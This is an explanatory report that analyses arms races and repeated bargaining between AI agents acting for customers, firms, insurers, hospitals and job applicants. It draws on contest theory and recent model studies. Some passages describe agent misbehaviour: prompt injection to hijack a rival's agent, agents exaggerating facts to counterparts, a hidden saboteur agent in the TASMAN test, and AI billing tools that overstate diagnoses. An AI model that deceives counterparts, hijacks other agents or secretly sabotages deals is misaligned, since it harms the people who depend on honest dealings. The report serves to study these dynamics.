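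No experiment published in 2026 appears to have directly tested how commercial agents respond to each other's threats, or whether a conciliatory message leads them to de-escalate. Most buying-and-selling experiments measure prices and completed deals, and they more often show agents giving way than fighting. Liang and Xu's agents nearly always agreed, and agents in the study Vaccaro and Curhan describe usually accepted each other's offers. The agents in these experiments had no grievance and little reason to threaten anyone, so the results don't show whether they would retaliate.

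What happens when agents fail to agree may partly explain why these negotiations were more peaceful than the ones over road space. Liang and Xu's agents got nothing without an agreement. The road agents always got some of the road in the end, so they had less to lose by holding out. The customer and the firm also have something to fall back on, which makes their dispute more like the road negotiations. But the models and instructions differed too, and no experiment has varied only the fallback.

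Reports from real phone calls don't fill the gap. The AI caller that the California insurance worker described became more insistent, but she did not, so the pressure came only from the caller.

The most useful evidence for someone writing a mandate is on the effect of instructions, which Zhou and colleagues and Elbaum and Panter both tested directly. Telling an agent to take everything it can get, however much that harms the other side, is likely to cause a breakdown when the counterpart has similar orders. Payne's games are weaker evidence that it is also risky to describe the end of a negotiation as total defeat. A customer would be doing this if she told her agent, falsely, that this call was her last chance to recover the $120. She could instead tell it that the bank dispute is worth about $40 to her, and that it should end the call politely if the firm won't offer more.

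## Arms races between the parties who deploy agents

A better mandate can calm a single call, but the principals also decide which agents to use next and how often. A customer who got nowhere may pay for a stronger agent or have her current one call every day, and the firm may upgrade its own agent in response. This becomes an arms race when each side keeps investing in more or stronger agents because the other side does.

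Parties who deploy agents can race in capability, volume, or attack and defence. In a capability race, each side wants the agent that bargains better. An upgrade helps mainly while the other side lacks it, as when Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. In a volume race, each side makes more contacts, such as calls, appeals or applications. In a race between attack and defence, one side tries to fool or hijack the other's agent, for example by prompt injection, and the other tries to block these attacks.

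*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models attack and defence in the financial system, where both sides use AI agents that keep improving. In the model, detection becomes less effective over time because a filter that catches today's attacks needs more work whenever the attackers improve. Removing a dangerous power altogether protects against attackers of any skill. A refund cap works this way, although it also stops the firm's agent from settling a case in which the customer deserves the full $120. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it supports the logic of this argument but doesn't measure how much removing a power helps.

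### Cheaper contacts, and more of them

The volume race can be modeled as a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side chooses how much effort to make, and in the simplest version its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The loser doesn't get its effort back.

Suppose the customer and the firm can't split the $120 fee, and each contact improves one side's chance of winning all of it. If the customer spends x dollars and the firm y, her expected gain is

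120·x/(x + y) − x

An extra dollar of her spending raises the first term by 120·y/(x + y)², so she keeps spending until this equals 1. The firm does the same with 120·x/(x + y)². Both conditions hold only if x = y, which gives 120/(4x) = 1, so x = y = 30.

Each side spends $30, wins half the time and gains $30 on average. If the customer spent $20 instead, she would gain $28 on average, and if she spent $40, about $28.60. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for equilibrium spending with any number of contestants. The formula also gives spending of $30 per side here, and this is the only equilibrium in which the two sides choose definite amounts.

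Each side's $30 buys five contacts at $6 each, or 50 at 60 cents each. Cheaper agents therefore raise the total number of contacts from 10 to 100, while total spending stays at $60, half the value of the fee.

The incentive to automate comes from the period when only one side has done it:

| Customer's cost per contact | Firm's cost per contact | Customer's contacts | Firm's contacts | Each side spends | Customer's chance of winning |
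|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $6 | 5 | 5 | $30 | 50% |
| $0.60 | $6 | 16.5 | 1.7 | $9.92 | 91% |
| $0.60 | $0.60 | 50 | 50 | $30 | 50% |

In the middle row, the customer gains about $99 on average and the firm about $1. The firm can automate too, which returns both sides to $30. If the agents cost each side $10 per dispute, both end up with $20, although each had a good reason to buy one.

Still, this race has a limit, because the customer's best reply is never to spend more than $30, however much the firm spends. If the firm spent $60, she should spend about $25, and if it spent $120, she should give up.

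### What would break the result

The result depends on how well extra contacts work. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes a version in which each side's effort is raised to a power r before the two are compared. With r = 0.5, extra effort brings diminishing returns, and each side spends $15 on the fee. With r = 2, a small lead matters a lot, and each side spends $60, so together they spend the whole $120. At the extreme, the side with the greater effort always wins, and spending would also average $60 each. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) distinguishes this type of contest from Tullock's. But if the firm treats every contact about the same fee as one case, the tenth contact adds nothing, and the sides have no reason to race to make more contacts.

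A limit on contacts would let both sides save money when agents get cheaper. A limit of ten per side has no effect at $6 a contact, because each side wants only five. At 60 cents a contact, both sides use all ten and spend $6 each instead of $30.

The effect of cheaper effort also depends on how costs rise with effort. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), effort rises only with the square root of the ratio of the prize to the cost. Making effort ten times cheaper would then only about triple it, though spending would still stay the same. Bulk discounts would break an assumption of *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023), that extra output never gets cheaper as a contestant produces more. The paper notes that without its cost assumptions, there may be no pair of definite efforts that neither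 side would want to change.

The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. A firm that fears hundreds of similar claims might value winning at $240. By the general formula, it would then spend about $53 and the customer about $27, and she would win only a third of the time. With unequal stakes, the order in which they commit their spending also matters. If the firm commits first, its best choice is to spend $120, and the customer gives up. If the customer commits first, she spends $15 and the firm $45, so she wins a quarter of the time. When both sides value winning at $120, the order makes no difference. But *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when a few more contestants move one after another, their total spending can nearly equal the value of the prize.

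Cheaper contacts can raise total spending because people then pursue disputes they would otherwise have ignored. A customer won't make a call that costs her $6 to dispute a wrong charge of $4. If each contact costs 60 cents, she may make one or two, and the firm has to answer them.

### When spending feeds on itself

The $120 prize limits spending in Tullock's contest. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who studied the causes of war, modeled arms races without a prize. He described how rivals would behave if each reacted to the other's weapons without considering where this would lead.

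Let x be the firm's monthly spending on agents, in thousands of dollars, and y the spending of a bill-cutting service that disputes the firm's fees. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending, and a and b measure how strongly each side's own costs hold it back. g and h represent pressures to spend that don't depend on the rival, such as a standing grievance or a fall in the price of agents.

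Spending settles if ab > kl. If the service spends $1 more, the firm eventually adds k/a dollars, and the service then adds l/b dollars for each of those. The responses shrink from round to round if (k/a)(l/b) is below 1, which is equivalent to ab > kl, and grow if it is above 1.

With a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, both sides starting from nothing, two values of k and l give very different races:

| Month | Each side's spending, k = l = 0.5 | Each side's spending, k = l = 1.2 |
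|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

In the first case, spending settles at 2, or $2,000 a month, where the push from the rival (0.5 × 2) plus the constant 1 balances the restraint of 2. In the second, it eventually doubles about every three and a half months. Neither side could fund that growth for long, so the race would end when one side ran out of money or the two sides stopped behaving as the equations describe.

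One side can stop the runaway spending by reacting less. If the firm keeps k = 1.2 but the service lowers l to 0.5, spending settles at $5,500 a month for the firm and $3,750 for the service.

Nobody appears to have estimated these constants for companies that deploy agents. Tullock's contest suggests they should be low when the stakes are fixed, because when spending is near $30, a contestant barely reacts to a change in its rival's spending. A runaway race is more plausible when spending increases the amount at stake, or when principals match a rival's budget without considering what the extra money would gain them.

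### Approvals and appeals in health insurance

The best-documented race between automated systems involves American insurers, hospitals and patients. Part of it concerns prior authorisation, in which a doctor has to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient.

Insurers automated their refusals before patients had good tools for contesting them. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica reported. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, according to a Senate report that Healthcare Dive summarised. These figures can't show how much of the increase came from software. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026)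 reports that in a 2024 survey of large insurers, 37% used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims.

An executive at a hospital billing company said in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that insurers use AI to decide which requests pass automatically and which get extra scrutiny. She said this scrutiny can lead to a refusal, although insurers maintain that AI never refuses care. Hospitals then try to work out the criteria, and insurers can change them once hospitals have done so.

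Refusing requests cost insurers little because few people appealed. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older people, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of refusals, and 82% of those appeals succeed. At those rates, 1,000 requests lead to 100 refusals, 12 appeals and about 10 reversals, so about 90 refusals stand.

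AI has made appeals against health insurance denials much easier to write. Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer, had been refused a liver transplant several times before the company Claimable helped her write an appeal with AI. Her insurer then approved the transplant, and she received it in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Claimable also helped a California patient with an eleven-page appeal that cited federal regulations and case law, and he sent it to the insurer's chief executive and more than a dozen others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top*.

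Many of the refusals were wrong, so these appeals have some value, unlike the extra contacts in the fee contest. The Los Angeles Times reports that patients of five large insurers won about half their appeals in 2025. If people appealed all 100 refusals in the example and won at that lower rate, about 50 would be overturned instead of 10. The actual number may be smaller, since people who don't appeal now may have weaker cases.

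Each time a request goes back and forth, the insurer spends an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30, so three rounds cost the two sides $180 to $240. AI may make each round cheaper for the organisation that uses it, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute found no evidence yet of a lower average cost per claim once the price of the AI was included. At the institute's January 2026 workshop, one person on the hospitals' side complained that bots "don't get tired of asking questions", and several people described "bot wars" in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about each request.

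Tullock's contest model predicts this, but the institute heard it from managers and investors in a private meeting and did not count the messages. The saving may also appear later, once the systems have paid for themselves.

### Billing software on both sides

Hospitals seem to have moved first in the race over payment. American hospitals translate each patient's record into standard codes, and more complicated diagnoses usually bring higher payments. AI tools now listen to consultations, write the notes and search records for conditions the hospital could add to the bill.

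Hospitals have a large incentive to buy AI note-takers. After one hospital group introduced the technology, its revenue rose by an average of $1,004 a month per clinician, according to a vendor's report cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. The institute estimates that these tools save each doctor only about two hours a year.

Insurers say they are paying more because medical records make patients look sicker, even though the patients are no sicker. More intensive medical coding cost Blue Cross Blue Shield companies about $942 million over two years, according to research by their association described in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). Of this, $653 million came from more than 55,000 additional cases that hospitals classed as complex, or about $11,800 per case, according to Digital Trends' *There’s another reason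 to scoff at AI*.

The most persuasive evidence concerns mothers who had just given birth. At hospitals with fast-growing billing, the share diagnosed with anaemia from severe blood loss rose from 3% in 2022 to 15% in early 2025, according to Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. The share who received a transfusion rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. At other hospitals, diagnoses rose from 5% to 7% and transfusions from 0.6% to 1.1%. Fortune (2026) reported that an audit of the hospital system where this diagnosis had risen fastest found that fewer than 20% of cases met the clinical criteria.

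Even so, this doesn't establish how much AI added to the total. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents the insurers that pay the bills, compared hospitals and did not test the software. Its report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, attributes only about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to more intensive coding that came without extra care for patients. Fortune reports that labour and supplies remain larger causes of rising costs.

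Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) reports that a standard measure of how ill patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The association also accuses insurers of "downcoding", or paying for a simpler treatment than the hospital billed, often automatically and without reading the record, so that the hospital has to appeal. It adds that insurers themselves exaggerated illness when this raised their Medicare payments. Each side therefore presents its software as a defence against the other's, like the parties in Pruitt's conflict spirals.

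Downcoding also pushes bystanders into the race. If an insurer cuts payments to all hospitals because some use AI to bill more, a small rural hospital without AI loses revenue even though it never gained from the higher billing, and its best response may be to buy the software too.

### Why the insurance race has not settled

TechTarget's *75% of health systems face rising claim denial rates* reports on a 2026 survey of 204 people who manage hospital and clinic billing. Of these, 75% said insurers were denying more claims, and 64% said they would definitely or probably invest in AI for this work. In addition, 78% said insurers were changing their policies more often, up from 67% in 2022. Experian Health, which ran the survey, sells claims-management software, so it has an interest in these answers. HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026) reports that some denials now arrive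 within seconds.

The dispute can also move to a later stage, because an insurer that approves treatment more readily can still contest the bill afterwards. *Clinical Denials*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that promotes a company selling AI for appeals, reports that refusals of prior authorisation fell by 7.7% in 2024, while refusals on grounds of medical necessity rose by 5% and requests for more information rose by 5.4%.

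Unlike the $120 fee, the stakes in billing grow as software gets better at finding things to bill, which gives hospitals more to gain and insurers more to recover. Restraint is also weak, because insurers can pass higher costs on through premiums. In Richardson's terms, the reactions are strong and the braking is weak. Jennifer Oliva, a law scholar, told PBS that insurers would probably answer patients' AI with more AI of their own.

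One company could supply both sides. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that subsidiaries of UnitedHealth have filed patents on systems that write requests for treatment, approve or refuse them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals. The patents don't show that the company has used these systems.

### Job applications

Employers used software to filter job applications years before language models could write them. Applicants responded with tools that tailor a CV to the advertisement and apply to dozens of jobs at a time. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier. A weaker job market and one-click forms may explain part of the rise.

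Job applicants mostly race against each other. Suppose 100 people want a job that is worth $1,000 more to each of them than their next-best option. By the formula for Tullock contests with more than two players, each would spend $9.90 on applying, but together they would spend $990, almost the full $1,000. With two applicants, the total would be $500. An employer that buys better screening software doesn't change this, because applicants still have to beat one another.

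The larger harm may be that employers can no longer learn much about an applicant from a good application. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found that employers on Freelancer.com, a website for freelance work, used to pay more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job, because writing one took effort, but stopped doing so after language models arrived. When they simulated a market in which written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These percentages come from a model fitted to one website, so they may not apply to permanent jobs.

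This race is unlikely to settle while applicants can send another application with almost no effort. Employers can escape it by relying on something applicants can't produce so easily, such as a supervised test or an in-person interview, but that brings back the cost they were using software to avoid.

### High-frequency trading

Stock markets show what can happen after years of a race between machines. By the late 2000s, fast trading firms had taken over most market making, the business of offering to buy and sell shares and earning the difference between the two prices. Investors gained at first because automated trading narrowed that difference (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

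But the exchanges processed orders one at a time, in the order they arrived. Suppose a firm is offering shares at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.05. It tries to cancel the offer while its rivals try to buy, and whichever message arrives first wins. A lead of a few millionths of a second is enough, so every firm has to invest in speed.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examined price gaps between two investments that follow the same American share index. As traders became faster, the typical gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to only 7 in 2011, but the profit they were racing for in a typical gap hardly changed.

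Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), using 2.2 billion messages from 43 days of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, which made it possible to identify who lost each race. According to a summary in *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), each of the largest companies' shares had about one race a minute, the races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

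An average race was worth half of the smallest possible price change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about $5 for every $100,000 traded, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. The traders mostly pass this cost on to investors, including people whose pension funds buy shares. Ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

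This race continues and seems to have become a permanent expense for the firms. The potential profit limits what they will spend, and few newcomers can match the leaders' speed. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* found orders arriving within microseconds of each other in Chicago futures markets and gives such races as the most likely explanation, but the public data don't include the losing attempts.

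Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders and executing them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that being slightly faster would rarely matter. According to later work by Budish and others, cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), exchanges have had little reason to adopt this because they earn money by selling speed.

### Do contact centres fit the pattern?

Contact centres could face an arms race in the number of contacts. In Contact Center Pipeline's *Are You Ready for Bots to Call?*, the consultant Jim Davies warns that a customer's agent could open cases with ten companies at once and follow up on all of them every hour. He offers no data, and AI agents still make only a small share of calls. There appear to be no published figures on whether a typical dispute now takes more contacts than it used to.

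Hourly follow-ups for a week would mean 168 contacts, or about $100 at 60 cents each. A customer who paid for each contact wouldn't make that many, since it is far more than the fifty in the Tullock contest. But a customer with a monthly subscription may pay nothing extra for another call, while the firm pays to answer every one.

Repeated calls work best when the answers vary. If each call has an independent 10% chance of reaching a handler who grants the full refund, a caller has a 41% chance of getting it within five calls and a 99.5% chance within fifty. If the firm's agents all see the same record and apply the same policy, the fiftieth answer should match the first. But language models don't always answer consistently, as the repeated questions in Jensen and colleagues' crisis test showed, so the firm can't assume automation alone will remove the reason to call again.

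There is also a good case that automation will save both sides money, because in most contacts the customer and the firm want the same outcome. When a customer wants to change an address or find out when an engineer will arrive, neither side gains from another call once the request is handled.

Suppose a firm receives 900 routine queries a month and has ten disputes over $120 fees. Each routine query takes one contact, which costs the customer and the firm the same amount, and each dispute is a Tullock contest.

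| | At $6 a contact | At 60 cents a contact |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts about routine queries | 900 | 900 |
| Contacts about disputes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both sides' spending on routine queries | $10,800 | $1,080 |
| Both sides' spending on disputes | $600 | $600 |
| Total spending | $11,400 | $1,680 |

The number of contacts nearly doubles while total spending falls by 85%, so whether a manager sees an arms race or a success would depend on which figure they watch. Disputes' share of the spending rises from 5% to 36%, which would give the firm much more reason to settle them early.

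Firms could lose some of this saving if cheap contacts bring in many more small disputes or if the firms keep paying to upgrade their agents. But they have more control than a hospital facing an insurer. A broadband company, for example, can recognise a second call about a fee as part of the same case, and it can refund a $4 charge without argument when answering the calls would cost more.

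## Stability when the parties meet again

A firm that settles small claims early may find its dealings with customers' agents more stable, but that could mean any of four things:

| Sense of stability | In the fee dispute |
|---|---|
| The exchange ends | The call reaches a refund, a refusal or a handover within a reasonable time |
| Neither principal gains by changing its mandate | Given the firm's instructions, the customer couldn't do better with different ones, and the same holds for the firm |
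| Results don't swing when a model, vendor or role changes | The refund stays about the same after either side updates or replaces its agent |
| Spending doesn't grow over time | Neither side keeps paying for more calls or stronger agents |

One of these can hold without another. Two warm agents that split the $50 surplus evenly finish their call quickly, but either principal could raise its gain from $25 to $40 by switching to a hard agent. In the war of attrition at a cent a minute, neither side gains by changing its instructions, yet the average call lasts four days. Calls may be short and mandates settled, but refunds can still jump when the firm changes its supplier, as buyers' shares did when Liang and Xu replaced one provider's seller with another's. If Richardson's condition for a settled arms race fails, both budgets can keep growing even though every call ends promptly.

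Stability isn't always good for everyone, either. Sellers' agents that keep the price of broadband at $60 could meet all four conditions while customers overpay.

### When honesty pays

If two sides expect to meet again, each has to consider how its conduct today will affect the next dispute. Suppose a bill-cutting service brings the firm one dispute after another. In each, both agents choose whether to report the facts honestly or exaggerate. The service's score comes first in each cell:

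| | Firm's agent is honest | Firm's agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Service's agent is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Service's agent exaggerates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single dispute, an agent scores higher by exaggerating whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other agent does not exaggerate, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent does. Both agents therefore exaggerate and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if neither had exaggerated.

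Now let p be the chance, after each dispute, that the two sides will have another. Both mandates tell the agent to be honest until the other side exaggerates, and then to exaggerate for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If both stay honest, each expects a total of 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, which equals 3/(1 − p). An agent that exaggerates now scores 5 and then 1 in every later dispute, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Honesty is at least as good if

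3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, and therefore

p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Exaggeration gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later dispute. When p is 0.5, the two sides have one later dispute on average, so the expected loss equals the gain.

If later points are also worth less than points today, the discount factor multiplies p. A 60% chance of meeting again and a discount factor of 0.8 give 0.48, which is just below the minimum. The minimum also depends on the game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) computes it for five games and finds that one of them, where players mainly have to coordinate, needs no prospect of another round.

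The same threat can hold down spending. In the Tullock contest over the $120 fee, each side makes 50 contacts at 60 cents each and gains $30 on average. If the service and the firm each made only one contact per dispute, each would gain $59.40 on average. The service could cheat by making 13 contacts, which would bring it about $104 on average in that dispute. But if the firm then returned to 50 contacts for good, the service would lose money overall by cheating as long as the chance of another dispute was above about 0.6.

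Honesty is only one possible equilibrium, however. If each side expects the other to exaggerate for ever, neither gains by being honest alone.

The threat disappears when both sides can foresee which dispute will be their last. Neither has future dealings to protect in that dispute, so both exaggerate. Since they will exaggerate then whatever happens now, they have no reason to hold back in the dispute before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dispute. The customer with the $120 fee is in this position, because she has already cancelled her contract and the firm may never deal with her again.

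### Tit for tat and misread moves

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the second tournament, entrants didn't know how long the games would be, so they couldn't plan to defect at the end.

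In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. Tit for tat had favourable opponents, because many entrants knew it had won before and designed programs that would cooperate with it. As a result, players cooperated in 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues held a larger tournament with 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came only 16th, behind several programs that computers had trained for the game.

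Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose speech recognition turns "fifteen days' notice" into "fifty", and the firm's agent records an honest claim as an exaggeration. It retaliates in the next dispute, the service's agent retaliates in the one after, and the two take turns scoring 5 and 0. Their average falls from 3 points to 2.5. Another mistake may return both agents to honest claims or leave both exaggerating. However rare the mistakes, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points over a long enough series, the same as if each had tossed a coin in every dispute to decide whether to exaggerate.

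A grim trigger is even more fragile, because one misread move ends cooperation permanently. If each side has a 1% chance of a mistake in each dispute, cooperation lasts about 50 disputes on average.

When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random in the original tournament, tit for tat lost first place and the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. This is a harsh test of the entrants' skill because they had not designed their programs for such errors, but it is realistic for agents communicating by telephone.

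*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses three remedies. A generous player sometimes leaves a defection unpunished. A contrite player doesn't strike back when the other side retaliates for its mistake. A third strategy, Pavlov, changes its move whenever its last score was low.

With these payoffs, a player who exaggerates once and then returns to honesty gains 2 points, but loses 3 in the next dispute if the other side retaliates. If the two are certain to meet again, exaggerating brings no gain on average as long as the other side retaliates at least two times in three. The firm's agent could therefore forgive up to a third of apparent exaggerations without encouraging more.

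### Who is the repeated player?

The customer may have one fee dispute in several years, while the firm has thousands. If millions of people use agents from a few vendors, the vendor that supplies hers could also have agents in thousands of disputes with the same firm. The vendor sets its agents' default behaviour, so the firm may in effect be negotiating repeatedly with the vendor.

The customer's interests can differ from the vendor's. The customer would gain 2 points from exaggeration and lose nothing later, but the vendor's other customers would be worse off if the firm stopped believing the vendor's agents. A vendor that cares about this might make its agents stick to the facts, which helps its customers as a group but may leave this customer with a smaller refund. She would then have a reason to look for a less scrupulous agent.

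*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models vendors that each advise many clients and try to maximise their clients' total payoff. In a single round, delegating to these vendors changes the equilibrium only if some vendor advises clients in more than one role in the same interaction. If one vendor's agents represent only customers and the other's represent only firms, the results are the same as if the clients had chosen for themselves.

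If vendors serve both sides, a large market share can put a vendor's clients at a disadvantage. In one example, two clients who cooperate lose 2 points each, and two who defect lose 4 each. If only one cooperates, that client loses 5 and the other loses nothing. One vendor advises 90% of the clients and another advises the remaining 10%. The large vendor tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet each other. The small vendor tells its clients to defect, and they lose 0.4 points on average, while the large vendor's clients lose 2.3. In a game that rewards clients for being in the majority, the large vendor does better.

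Shaki and colleagues prove that vendors who play repeatedly and care enough about the future can approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. It permits cooperation but doesn't predict it, and it also permits outcomes that are bad for most clients.

The hard part of the proof is identifying which vendor deviated. A vendor can see how its clients' counterparts behaved, but not which vendor advised them. In the solution, one vendor at a time is under review and makes test moves at random moments. If behaviour then changes by more than that vendor could have caused alone, another vendor must be deviating, and the review moves to another vendor. If the vendor under review deviates too often, the others punish it.

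Real vendors have no such arrangement, and the proof assumes that everyone knows the market shares and that clients always obey. Shaki and colleagues present the work as forward-looking theory and make no claims about current products. But a firm already faces the attribution problem when an agent calls from an unfamiliar number without saying who made it. If one vendor's agents start to exaggerate and the firm can't tell vendors apart, it can only respond by trusting every AI caller less, including the honest ones.

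### Repeated dilemmas with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating a game makes language models cooperate. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games in every pairing, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds.

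In the table, 0% is what players would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more.

| Arrangement | Average result | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A new partner each round, whose own record is visible | 32% | not tested |
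| The same, with the records of past partners too | 23% | not tested |
| A mediator that can act for both sides | 70% | 100% |
| A binding contract with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Repetition with one partner worked much better than reputation, where each player had a record but kept meeting new partners. Tewolde and colleagues show that both arrangements can sustain full cooperation in theory, so theory doesn't explain the gap. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. More information about past partners also reduced cooperation.

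These results suggest that it matters a great deal whether the firm can recognise the vendor behind a call. If it can, the two have something like a repeated relationship. Otherwise the firm sees only new customers with records attached, and has to rely on reputation, which these models used poorly.

A longer memory may not help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examined seven models, including Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, in four games with a 99% chance of another round. It reports that expanded recall weakened their intention to cooperate. An agent that remembers every past conflict has more reasons to retaliate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which GPT-4 defected permanently after one bad experience, even if the other player later cooperated. This is a grim trigger strategy, under which a single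 misread move can end cooperation permanently.

Models also differ greatly in how they play the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, they played games that they knew would last ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, whereas people usually do so 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Models that don't know which round is the last can't plan to defect in it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where players didn't know when the game would end and could exchange messages, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds.

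A firm can't assume that its next agent will behave like its current one. In the comparison of 25 models, cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions. On these figures, a routine upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would roughly double an agent's defection rate, from 50% to 94%, despite the paper's warning that the agent would defect 33 times more often. Size may explain part of the drop in OpenAI's small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

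### Knowing whom to trust

In these games, each player sees exactly what the other did, whereas a negotiator usually has to work out from offers and refusals whether the other side is dealing in good faith. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called TASMAN, in which the same five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each deal settles five issues and needs four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Every project has at least seven possible deals that all four honest agents would accept, and they can pass any of them without the fifth agent's vote.

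Sarker and colleagues had agents score how much they trusted each other, from 0 to 1, after each negotiation. The agents carried only these scores into the next negotiation, with no transcript. The researchers compared three ways of scoring: a formula that counts good and bad behaviour, a fixed list of criteria, and criteria that the agents chose themselves. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received guidance on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting.

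The agents soon spotted the blocker. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, honest agents gave it their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But this knowledge alone did little for agreement. The table shows how often negotiations ended in a deal when agents chose their own criteria for trust:

| Model and honest agents | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
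| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two of four bargain hard | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two of four bargain hard | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of four bargains hard | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one of four bargains hard | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

None of the three scoring methods raised agreement significantly without guidance. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points, depending on the method and setting. Random scores with the same guidance did not raise agreement significantly, so the agents needed accurate information as well as advice on using it.

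Sarker and colleagues also gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had produced. In the setting with one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the unguided agents, which therefore had enough information to do better.

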